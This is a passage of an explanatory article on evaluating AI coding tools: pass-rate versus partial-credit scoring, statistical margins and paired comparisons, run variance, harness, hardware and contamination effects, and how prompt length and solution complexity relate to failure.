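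| Model | Expected if failures were independent | Actual strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27% | 44.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.5% | 14.9% |

Claude Opus 5 exceeds its expected rate by more than GPT-5.6-Sol does, which suggests that Opus's failures were concentrated in fewer games. GPT-5.6-Sol passed all the prerequisite checks, such as whether the game starts and the interface works, while Opus failed about 9 of 102. A game that fails a prerequisite check will probably fail many other checks too. A few badly broken games would lower Opus's average a good deal while causing it to fail only a few tasks, which is a likely reason for the reversed ranking.

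A single fault can make many checks fail. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of the driving game *Turbo Smash Beast*, time stopped whenever the evaluator reset the game or loaded a situation. The car could not move after that, so the checks on acceleration, coasting and other driving behavior all failed. The model had tested the interface and the driving separately, but it had never tested driving after loading a situation.

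Many failed attempts, though, come close to success. *GameSWE* (2026), which evaluates coding agents inside running games, examined 389 attempts, by seven models, that failed tests of the requested change. In 180 (46%), the program failed at most two of these tests and passed at least as many as it failed. Only 54 attempts (14%) failed every test, and in another 25 an error in the game modification kept most tests from producing a result. The remaining 130 were in between. The strict pass rate counts all 389 as failures, while an averaged score would give most of the 180 near misses substantial credit.

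### What to publish with the scores

Evaluators should publish the shares of correct, partly correct and completely wrong programs along with both scores. Copilot's strict pass rate and averaged correctness both rose, so those scores alone don't show that its complete failures also increased. Readers can also use the shares and the averaged score to calculate the mean score of the partly correct programs.

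The two scores alone give only the mean score of all failed programs, including those that passed no tests. This is averaged correctness minus the strict pass rate, divided by the share of unsolved problems. On RECUBE it is 37% for GPT-5 and 32% for GPT-5 Mini with its extra tools. A mean of 37% could come from programs that all passed about a third of their tests, or from a mixture of near misses and complete failures. Yang's team avoid this ambiguity by plotting how many ProgramBench tasks reach each percentage of tests passed.

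The number of tests per problem determines how far apart the two scores can be. If the average score is 95% on problems with two tests, at least 90% of the programs pass both. With 20 tests per problem, the strict pass rate could be 0%, because every program could fail one test. Evaluators should report the range of tests per problem as well as the mean, since a benchmark can contain problems with two tests and problems with hundreds.

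Both scores also need to cover the same tasks. Zhang's team ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 games with limits of 30, 60 and 120 turns, a turn being one step of the agent's work. With 30 turns, only 10 games reached the evaluation, and these passed 94.0% of the core checks. With 120 turns, all 47 reached it, and they passed 86.7%. The strict pass rate, which the team calculated over all 47 games, rose from 14.9% to 38.3%. The check rate fell because it left out the 37 games that didn't reach the evaluation with 30 turns. If they had counted as failures, it would have been about 20% with 30 turns.

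Results for each problem are better still, because a reader can calculate everything else from them. Zhang's team also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two harnesses. It solved 18 tasks in each, but a reader couldn't tell from the totals that only ten tasks were solved in both. Yetiştiren's team published a spreadsheet of their results, but the public leaderboard of Heiner and colleagues has only one pass rate per model.

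In a 2023 evaluation, Copilot generated one program for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, which had an average of 7.7 tests each. Of these programs, 76 were correct, 38 were partly correct and 50 were wrong. The strict pass rate was 46.3%, and the averaged correctness was 59.85%, with crashed programs scored as 0.

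## Comparing scores between tools

Copilot's 46.3% on HumanEval would probably have been different with other problems, on another run, or with other software around the model. A gap between two scores is evidence of a difference between the tools only if the gap is larger than these factors can produce, or if the evaluators kept these factors the same for both tools.

### Chance in the choice of problems

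The 164 problems in HumanEval stand for a much larger number of short Python problems that someone could have written. If they were a random sample of that larger set, the standard error would show how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next. For a strict pass rate p on n problems, it is:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Copilot's score of 46.3% on 164 problems has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is ±7.6 points, and Copilot's true rate probably lay between 38.7% and 53.9%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so at a score of 50% it is ±7.7 points with 164 problems and ±4.4 with 500. The margin doesn't account for differences between these problems and other kinds of programming, such as repairing a repository.

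The formula fails near 0% and 100%. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on 80 problems in each of four deliberately strange programming languages. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 in one of them, Befunge-98, so the formula gives a margin of zero. The paper uses the Wilson interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, which here runs from 95.4% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 95.4% would still solve all 80 problems about 2% of the time.

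### Two tools on the same problems

Two tools usually attempt the same problems, and a hard problem tends to defeat both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the results problem by problem. In one experiment from *Same Model, Different Harness*, a single model attempted 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two configurations of its harness. Configuration A solved 43 tasks and configuration B solved 72:

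| | B solved the task | B failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved the task** | 38 | 5 |
| **A failed the task** | 34 | 92 |

McNemar's test uses only the 39 tasks on which the configurations differ, because the other 130 don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 39 would be as likely to favor A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 5 would then be about 2 in a million.

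Testing both tools on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. B's lead of 17.2 points has a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error would have been 5.1 points if A and B had attempted separate samples of tasks.

The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the lead. A computer draws 169 tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates the lead from both tools' results on those tasks. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of leads, which was 10.7 to 23.7 points here. In a milder version of the experiment, B solved 87 tasks and A solved 76. The bootstrap interval was 0.6 to 13.0 points, which excludes zero, but McNemar's test gave a 6% chance of a split this uneven, just above the usual 5% limit. Because the two methods disagree on whether this lead is significant, it is weak evidence that B is better.

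Both methods treat the tasks as independent, although the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from only 12 repositories. A configuration that happens to suit one repository gains on many tasks at once. When the same study compared repositories instead of tasks and corrected for running six tests, B's gain in solved tasks remained significant on SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified.

The leaderboard in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 16 agents on how much they speed up 32 scientific programs without changing what the programs compute. The score is the mean share of running time saved, and an incorrect program scores zero. Every agent was correct on at least 26 tasks, so the benchmark mostly compares speed, but the same statistical methods apply to correctness scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 49.2%. The bootstrap interval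 for Sonnet's lead over Opus was 0.0 to 17.3 points, and for Opus's lead over Sol 0.1 to 18.2 points. Below these three, the intervals did not distinguish any agent from its neighbor in the ranking.

Of the 120 pairs of agents, 64 had an interval that excluded zero. About six would have done so by chance if all the agents had been equally good. Most of the 64 differences are therefore real, but an interval that starts at 0.1 is weak evidence of a difference by itself.

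### Does partial credit make a comparison sharper?

Per-problem scores between 0 and 1 vary less than pass/fail results with the same mean. The mean is 50% whether 100 programs each pass half of their tests or 50 pass every test and 50 pass none, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.5, the largest possible, in the second. The variance is at most mean × (1 − mean), reaching that limit only when every score is 0 or 1. The standard error of Copilot's averaged correctness in 2023 was between 3.3 and 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 for its strict pass rate.

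Averaged scores are less noisy, but this helps only if the gap between the tools doesn't shrink as well. Copilot led CodeWhisperer by 15 points on the strict pass rate but by only 8 on averaged correctness. If we treat the two tools' results as separate samples, the lead is 2.9 standard errors on the strict pass rate and at most 1.8 on averaged correctness. The strict pass rate gives the stronger evidence here, even though it is the noisier score.

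Averaging the share of tests passed is more useful when tools solve almost no tasks. On FeatureBench, which asks agents to add features to repositories, configuration A solved 2 of 183 tasks and B solved 3, too small a difference to show which is better. But the mean share of target tests that passed after the agent's changes was 10.5% for A and 19.6% for B, and B did better than A on 47 tasks and worse on 9. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals for the two measures were about equally wide (14 points for the share of target tests and 13 for solved tasks), so averaging did not improve precision.

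### Variation between identical runs

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's programs differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. They sent each of 829 problems to GPT-3.5 five times. The problems came from APPS, HumanEval and CodeContests (the contest problems collected for AlphaCode). The researchers counted the tests that each program passed and also compared the programs' outputs test by test.

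| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of tests passed | 16% | 42% | 63% |
| Mean gap between the best and worst of five programs | 24 points | 35 points | 53 points |
| Problems on which no test gave the same output all five times | 75.8% | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| The same, at temperature 0 | 43.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |

The first three rows are for temperature 1, the default. The model's output still varied at temperature 0, which should make it repeat itself exactly. Ouyang's team mention rounding in the calculations and the model's architecture as possible reasons. They also reviewed 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21.1% took such variation into account. GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

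Variation between runs on single problems largely cancels out in the total. On HumanEval, the variance of a problem's five scores averaged 0.09. If the problems vary independently, a run's average correctness over all 164 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.09/164), or about 2.3 percentage points.

The scores of 2026 agents vary by a similar amount. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. The pass@1 of the same model and harness differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes their analysis, it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and are based on a single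 run.

An overall score can stay nearly the same between runs while the results on individual test cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times in the same configuration, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points. But of the 32 test cases, 15 passed the pass/fail check every time, 1 failed every time, and 16 changed between runs.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks in three rounds. It scored agents on how many of the rules in their instructions they followed, not on whether their code worked. An agent's score on a single task differed by an average of 15.6 points between its best and worst rounds. That is more than the 13.7-point gap between the first- and last-ranked models, and the paper concludes that one round is not enough to rank neighboring models.

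The 15.6-point range over three rounds is for a single task, while each model's overall score is an average over 60 tasks and so varies much less. If the tasks vary independently, that range implies a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points for a model's overall score in one round. Six of the 11 gaps between neighboring models are smaller than 1 point, so another round could easily swap those models, but it would be unlikely to move the first model (85.9%) to last place (72.1%). The choice of grader may matter more, because a language model took part in 87% of the verdicts. When Huang's team had a different model judge a sample again, the new verdict matched the original in only 62% of 116 cases.

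Liu and colleagues ran two of their agents three times. The standard deviation of the overall score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Part of this variation came from the measurement. When the team judged 173 finished programs twice more, ten were judged correct once and incorrect once. Eight agents had run three times on an earlier version of the benchmark. The first, second and last places were the same in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed rank.

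Repeated runs reduce only the variation between attempts at the same problem, so they can show very precisely which tool is better on a benchmark's problems but not whether the result would hold for other problems. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the benchmark DeepSWE uses four attempts per task and that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on the command line, requires at least five. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks give much weaker evidence about new tasks than one attempt at each of 445 tasks.

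### The harness and the rest of the set-up

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Sydney Lewis measures how much the harness contributes by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing only the configuration of one harness, Yuj.

In the control configuration (A in the example above), the model receives the whole conversation in order, including every file it has opened and every test log. The run stops when this text no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. In configuration B, the harness starts shortening older tool results when the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the newest four results complete and only the beginning and end of the others, cutting more the older they are. If work stalls, for example because a command keeps failing in the same way, the harness prompts the model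 to change its approach. It also corrects or blocks a few predictable command errors.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Lewis ran on her own server, with one attempt per task in each configuration:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Context window (tokens) | Target tests repaired, A → B | Tasks solved, A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 28% → 49% | 43 → 72 |
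| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43,008 | 54% → 60% | 76 → 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 262,144 | 69% → 69% | 102 → 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 15% → 33% | 31 → 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 262,144 | 45% → 45% | 101 → 99 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 47,104 | 11% → 20% | 2 → 3 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 262,144 | 24% → 31% | 5 → 5 |

With a small window, the control runs often ran out of space and ended, while the B runs continued. On SWE-bench Verified, B took 6,517 steps in total and A took 3,280, so part of B's gain came from doing more work. With the largest window, B's advantage disappeared on both SWE-bench sets, and B still did better only on the share of target tests repaired on FeatureBench.

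Three more models gained from configuration B on the 169 tasks with the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25, and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. Qwen3.6 solved more tasks than Devstral in both configurations, 43 to 22 in A and 72 to 53 in B. But an evaluator who ran Devstral in configuration B and Qwen3.6 in configuration A would have ranked Devstral higher, by 53 to 43.

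The study covers only four compressed open-weight models, with one attempt per task, so it can't measure variation between runs. Lewis also built the harness herself and chose its settings after trying it on tasks from the same benchmark families. The tight windows make the effect unusually large. It is much smaller for a leading model on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in the Terminus 2 harness, each with a margin of ±2.3 points. Sharma's team saw similar results when they reran two of their strongest agents in another harness.

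Organizations that publish rankings now often score the model and harness together. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports each combination separately. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable 5.1 in Claude Code leads the company's Coding Agent Index with 70, ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 67. This means one product did slightly better than the other, but the difference can't be attributed to the model alone. Harnesses also change between releases, so the version matters too. To measure this effect, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code.

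Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six processor and memory settings, from a strict limit at the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, agents could succeed with wasteful methods, such as installing large software packages for a small calculation. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the configurations.

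Time limits favor faster tools. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE evaluation, a one-hour limit would have cut off more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely or never use all of that time.

The number of samples has to match too. Sharma's team let each agent submit up to three programs per problem and told it how many hidden tests each one had passed, so the agents' solve rates are not comparable with pass@1, or with pass@3, where the attempts are independent.

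The format of the prompt can also affect whether a correct program is scored as correct. Ouyang's team found no clear signal separating code from ordinary text in ChatGPT's responses, so they added a line to each prompt asking for Python code in Markdown, which can mark off blocks of code. A tool that doesn't follow such a request can fail even if its code is correct. In the 2023 comparison of three tools, only ChatGPT received its prompts in a chat, so the prompt format differed along with the tool.

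Evaluators must also decide how to score tasks a model does not finish. On Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks after flagging the work as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu's team counted these as failures, which gave Opus 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks it scored 65.6%. Some evaluators let a second model finish such attempts. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for the three tasks would have raised Opus's score to 65.2% and cut Sonnet's lead from 8.0 points to 2.2.

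### Scores from different years

Newer tools have an advantage on old benchmarks if their training data included the problems or solutions. This contamination can raise a score without any improvement in programming ability. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its issues and fixes come from popular open-source projects.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and might have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

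OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. These findings prove that models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how many points this added to the models' scores.

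Later scores support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's reviewers, at least 82 of the 500 tasks have serious flaws, but Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the solutions, guessed the developers' choices, or both.

A benchmark is saturated when the best tools solve nearly everything, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Sharma's team compared published scores for their six agents. The best and worst were 6.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points apart on the four strange languages. Kimi K2.5 was in the middle of the group on SWE-bench Verified and last on the strange languages. Such languages are far from ordinary work and probably exaggerate the differences, but the comparison shows that a small gap on a nearly saturated benchmark is weak evidence that tools will perform similarly on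 other tasks.

GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval in 2024, with a margin of error of ±4.6 points, about half the distance left to 100%. The problems and solutions have been public since 2021, so contamination is at least as likely as on SWE-bench Verified. Researchers still use HumanEval to test small models and training methods, but it can't rank the leading tools of 2026. SWE-bench Verified can't rank them either, and OpenAI and Vals AI have both dropped it.

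SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, lasted only a few months in that role. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its index in mid-June 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8 and did not name a replacement.

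No single benchmark has become dominant. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is among the most prominent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists it as one of the model's main evaluations. Its maintainers keep revising the tasks and remove any that every latest-generation model solves in all five attempts. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, down from 74, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. Other new benchmarks use original tasks, as DeepSWE does, or private ones.

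Private tasks protect against contamination, but there are usually few of them. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from businesses and has only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8% over eight attempts at each task. If all 80 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual standard error is higher and could be as much as 15 points.

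Scores from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable. Kimi K3 scored 19.0% on the first version of Accelerate Bench and 42.5% on version 1.1, although it ran with a lower reasoning setting the second time. Between the two versions, Liu's team had rewritten the task descriptions, repaired the scoring and moved to a different computing platform. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show what evaluators need to repeat. If the first number changes, they have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the existing attempts, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

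## Why longer and more complex prompts go with more failures

A tool's score averages over problems of very different difficulty, and tools tend to fail more often on those with long prompts and complicated solutions. Researchers have observed this pattern since 2021, but its cause is harder to establish.

### Measures of length and complexity

Researchers measure a prompt's length in words or tokens, sometimes leaving out the examples. They measure the amount of work a task requires by counting chained operations, which are steps a program must carry out one after another on the same data, or by features of a solution, such as its number of lines.

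Another common measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. To calculate it, one draws a diagram in which each node is a piece of code and each edge is a possible move from one piece to another. *DynaCode* (2025), a benchmark of nested functions, uses this formula:

**cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2P**

E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single function. A function that returns the larger of two numbers has four nodes: the comparison, the two possible results and the end. Two edges lead from the comparison to the results, and two lead from the results to the end. The complexity is therefore 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For an ordinary function, the complexity equals the number of loops and conditions plus one.

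The reference solution to HumanEval/0 has two loops and two conditions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5. Copilot's correct solution has one fewer condition, so its complexity is 4. A function that sorts the list and then compares neighbors has a complexity of 3, and so does the faulty version that skips the sorting. Cyclomatic complexity therefore describes a solution rather than the problem, and it can be the same for correct and incorrect code.

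### Chains of simple operations

Chen and colleagues built artificial problems from 13 simple operations on a string. Each operation has a one-line description, such as "convert the string s to lowercase", and a matching line of code. To make a problem, they joined several descriptions into one docstring and the matching lines of code into a reference solution. The order of operations can change the result. Replacing the spaces in "Hi all" with exclamation points and then deleting all exclamation points gives "Hiall", while the opposite order gives "Hi!all".

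Each additional operation cut the pass rate of the largest Codex model by a factor of roughly two to three. This is geometric decay. Suppose the model gets each operation right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all N operations right with probability p^N, and one more operation multiplies the pass rate by p. A pass rate that halves with each operation implies p = 0.5, and one that falls to a third implies p ≈ 0.33. The outcome is very different if p is close to 1:

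| Success per operation | 1 operation | 2 operations | 5 operations | 10 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 33% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

With a success rate of 0.99 per operation, the pass rate drops by only about one point with each of the first few operations and halves after 69, which is the solution of p^N = 0.5 for N, or ln 0.5 / ln 0.99. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on long sequences of reasoning steps, uses the same formula to estimate the length of task a model can manage. Strong tools have similar pass rates on short chains. With five operations, a success rate of 0.99 per operation gives a pass rate of 95%, and 0.999 gives 99.5%. With 100 operations, the pass rates are 37% and 90%.

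Chen's team considered the decay unlike human programming, because a person who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number. But some of their descriptions are ambiguous. For "remove every third character from the string", their code starts with the first character, so "abcdef" becomes "bcef", while a literal reading gives "abde". A careful programmer who couldn't see the tests would fail there too, and longer chains are more likely to include an ambiguous operation. The decay therefore probably overstates how much worse Codex was than a person.

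*Parsel* (2022) repeated the experiment with a separate function for each operation, which makes it possible to swap functions between two programs and test every combination. On longer chains, the combinations from two programs solved more problems than 16 complete Codex programs did. Combining helps because only one of the two versions of each function has to be right. If each operation is right half the time, at least one of 16 complete programs gets a chain of ten operations right 1.6% of the time. With two versions of each function, at least one version is right 75% of the time, so some combination works in 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of cases. This requires running up to 1,024 combinations, with tests good enough to identify a correct one.

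Codex also made mistakes in binding operations to variables, that is, in applying each operation to the right variable. In one example, a function receives four numbers, x, y, z and w. It should add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. Codex added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned only z × w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but Codex's function returns 12. The description is only 19 words long, so the problem would seem easy if judged by length. According to Chen's team, such mistakes are especially common when a docstring has many operations and variables.

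### Larger tasks for newer models

Newer models also do worse as tasks grow. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) combined N existing problems into one task. They did this with problems that involved repairing bugs, completing proofs about programs, judging how a program's running time grows, and deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Every model tested did worse as N increased. In the sharpest drop, the strongest model solved 94% of tasks at N = 1 but 35% at N = 3. If its failures on each part had been independent, it would have solved about 83% (0.94³) of the three-part tasks.

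The parts of a combined task can interfere with each other. Fang's team combined bugs only if each one's fix changes a file that another fix in the group also changes. In one task from a Python library for printing tables, the agent has to fix two bugs in the same file: hiding a named column shifts the headers, and an empty table gets headers it shouldn't have. The researchers checked that none of the parts was already solved in the combined program and that a reference solution passed the final tests, so impossible tasks do not explain the drop. But bugs that share a file with other bugs may be harder than average even on their own.

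A strict pass rate falls faster than p^N only if later steps become harder even for attempts that have made no mistakes so far. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* also attributes the faster fall to early errors corrupting later steps, but this can't lower a strict pass rate, because a program that must get every step right has already failed at its first error.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) measured both kinds of decline. Nine leading models, each with four attempts per task, worked through sequences of changes to software and built on their own earlier code:

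| | First fifth of the steps | Last fifth of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with every step passed so far, Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 19.2% |
| Attempts with every step passed so far, all models | 34.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of steps passed, all models | 40.7% | 27.8% |

The share of attempts without a failure can only fall as a task goes on, even if all steps are equally hard. The share of steps passed could stay level, so its decline is better evidence that later steps are harder for agents. They may be harder in themselves or because of flaws in the code the agents wrote earlier. Agents could still pass steps after an earlier failure. In the last fifth of the task, about two thirds of the successful steps came from attempts that had already failed at least one step.

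Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Nexus*, removed the bodies of functions from real repositories and had agents rebuild them from a description. They assigned each of 600 tasks to a difficulty level by the number of test files and the size of the reference solution, using the higher level when the two disagreed. The results are means for 12 models:

| Level | Test files | Lines changed in the reference solution | Tasks solved | Score with partial credit |
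|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–3 | 1–300 | 55.2% | 69.3% |
| Medium | 4–6 | 301–999 | 20.4% | 50.0% |
| Hard | 7–9 | 1,000 or more | 7.4% | 28.1% |

Some of the fall in solved tasks comes from how the levels are defined, because a task with more test files usually has more ways to fail. The partial-credit score, which gives more weight to tests of longer functions, fell by 59% from the easy to the hard level, while the share of tasks solved fell by 87%. Agents therefore completed a smaller part of the larger tasks, but the share of tasks solved exaggerates the difference. All 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are older than the current leading models.

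### Two examples from the 2023 comparison

Yetiştiren and colleagues studied Copilot, CodeWhisperer and ChatGPT and concluded that longer and more complex prompts led to lower correctness. They support this with two problems from the HumanEval benchmark and Copilot's answers to them.

The function `common` returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Its description is a single sentence followed by examples, and Copilot implemented the function correctly. The function `minPath` receives an N×N grid that contains every number from 1 to N² once. It has to return the smallest path through k cells. A path can start anywhere, moves between neighboring cells and may return to a cell. Two paths are compared number by number from the start. Copilot's version of `minPath` contained only `pass`, which does nothing.

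Yetiştiren's team extend the conclusion to all three tools, but they report no correlation between prompt length and correctness. Two problems out of 164 are very weak evidence, especially since this version of Copilot often wrote only `pass`. The path problem is also hard for a reason unrelated to its length. The smallest path starts at the 1 and alternates between it and its smallest neighbor. The prompt doesn't mention this shortcut, and without it a programmer has to search through a rapidly growing number of paths.

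### Correlations across whole benchmarks

*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) provides stronger evidence that long prompts go with failure. It compared the HumanEval problems that each of six models solved with those it failed. The models, which included GPT-4 and several much weaker ones, are all now outdated. The researchers counted the words in each prompt, excluding test cases, and the lines in a correct solution. For every model, the failed problems had significantly longer prompts and longer solutions. The effect sizes were 0.71 to 1.38 for prompts and 0.63 to 0.77 for solutions, and for each model prompt length separated the two groups more clearly than solution length did. If the effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, as their size suggests, a randomly chosen failed problem would have a longer prompt than a randomly chosen solved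 one roughly 70% to 85% of the time.

The researchers also classified 64% of the failed programs for prompts of more than 150 words as "garbage code", which includes meaningless fragments, programs made up only of comments, and programs that take an entirely wrong approach. Their summary gives the figure as about 60% of all outputs, although they had counted only failed ones. One example is `minPath`, whose prompt has 249 words. The researchers wrongly describe the task as finding the path with the smallest sum, so people can misread this prompt too.

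*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that, for mathematics problems, the share of models that failed had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the length of the prompt and 0.32 with the length of the reference solution. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Both correlations are small, but too large to be due to chance. Prompt length accounts for about 8% of the variation in how problems rank by the share of models that failed.

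In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) studied the complexity of reference solutions, not of prompts. They ran six models once on each of 865 problems from four benchmarks. The benchmarks include LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks that use external software libraries.

| Benchmark | Problems | Mean cyclomatic complexity | Mean lines of code | Failed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Failed by all six models |
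|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 1% | 1 |
| MBPP | 378 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 3% | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 9.0 | 29.5 | 31% | 35 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 4.7 | 15.9 | 74% | 76 |

On LiveCodeBench, a single measure such as cyclomatic complexity or length explained up to 32% of the variation in how many models failed a problem (a correlation of about 0.57). Sharifloo's team found no significant relationship on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that the number of models that failed varied little from problem to problem. All six models solved 113 of the 164 HumanEval problems and 318 of the 378 MBPP problems, while all six failed more than half of the BigCodeBench-Hard problems.

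BigCodeBench-Hard is harder than LiveCodeBench although its solutions are simpler. Many of its prompts are vague, and its tests check for details that the prompts omit, such as particular column names. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest on it, despite being the weakest model on HumanEval and MBPP. Some failures had nothing to do with the complexity of the code. In a task that required a loop over all addresses in a network, Llama passed by including every address, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it followed the usual convention of skipping two reserved addresses.

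Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, calculated 53 measures of the programs that models wrote, including cyclomatic complexity, the number of loops and the number of variables. They then trained a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict from these measures whether a program would pass its tests. They report that complexity is correlated with pass@1 and that the relationship is strongest on HumanEval, where the predictions for GPT-4o were 92.1% accurate. But 89% of GPT-4o's programs passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been about 89% accurate. The same comparison for the other cases, using the best of the five versions of the regression, is:

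| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy of the predictions | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 56% |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 | 71% | 68% |
| MBPP | GPT-4o | 74% | 68–70% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 | 66% | 55% |
| LeetCode | GPT-4o | 90% | 91–92% |
| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 81% |
| LeetCode | Llama 3.1 | 69% | 66% |

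The comparison is rough because the researchers may not have calculated both columns on exactly the same problems. Still, the 53 measures clearly improved on a constant guess in only two of the nine cases. Failed programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to be more complex than successful ones, while those by GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to be simpler. The complexity of a generated program is a poor guide to the complexity of the problem, since a program that consists only of `pass` has the lowest possible complexity however hard the task is.

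*DynaCode* deliberately varies complexity by sorting short functions into four levels of cyclomatic complexity and combining up to five functions from one level into a nested problem. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 74.4%, 48.7%, 56.2% and 42.3% from the simplest to the most complex level. All 12 models, which are now old, did worse on the fourth level than on the first, but seven of them did better on the third than on the second. Four models for which the paper compares ways of combining functions did better when each function passed its result to the next than when functions depended on several others.

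### Why a correlation with length does not show that length does harm

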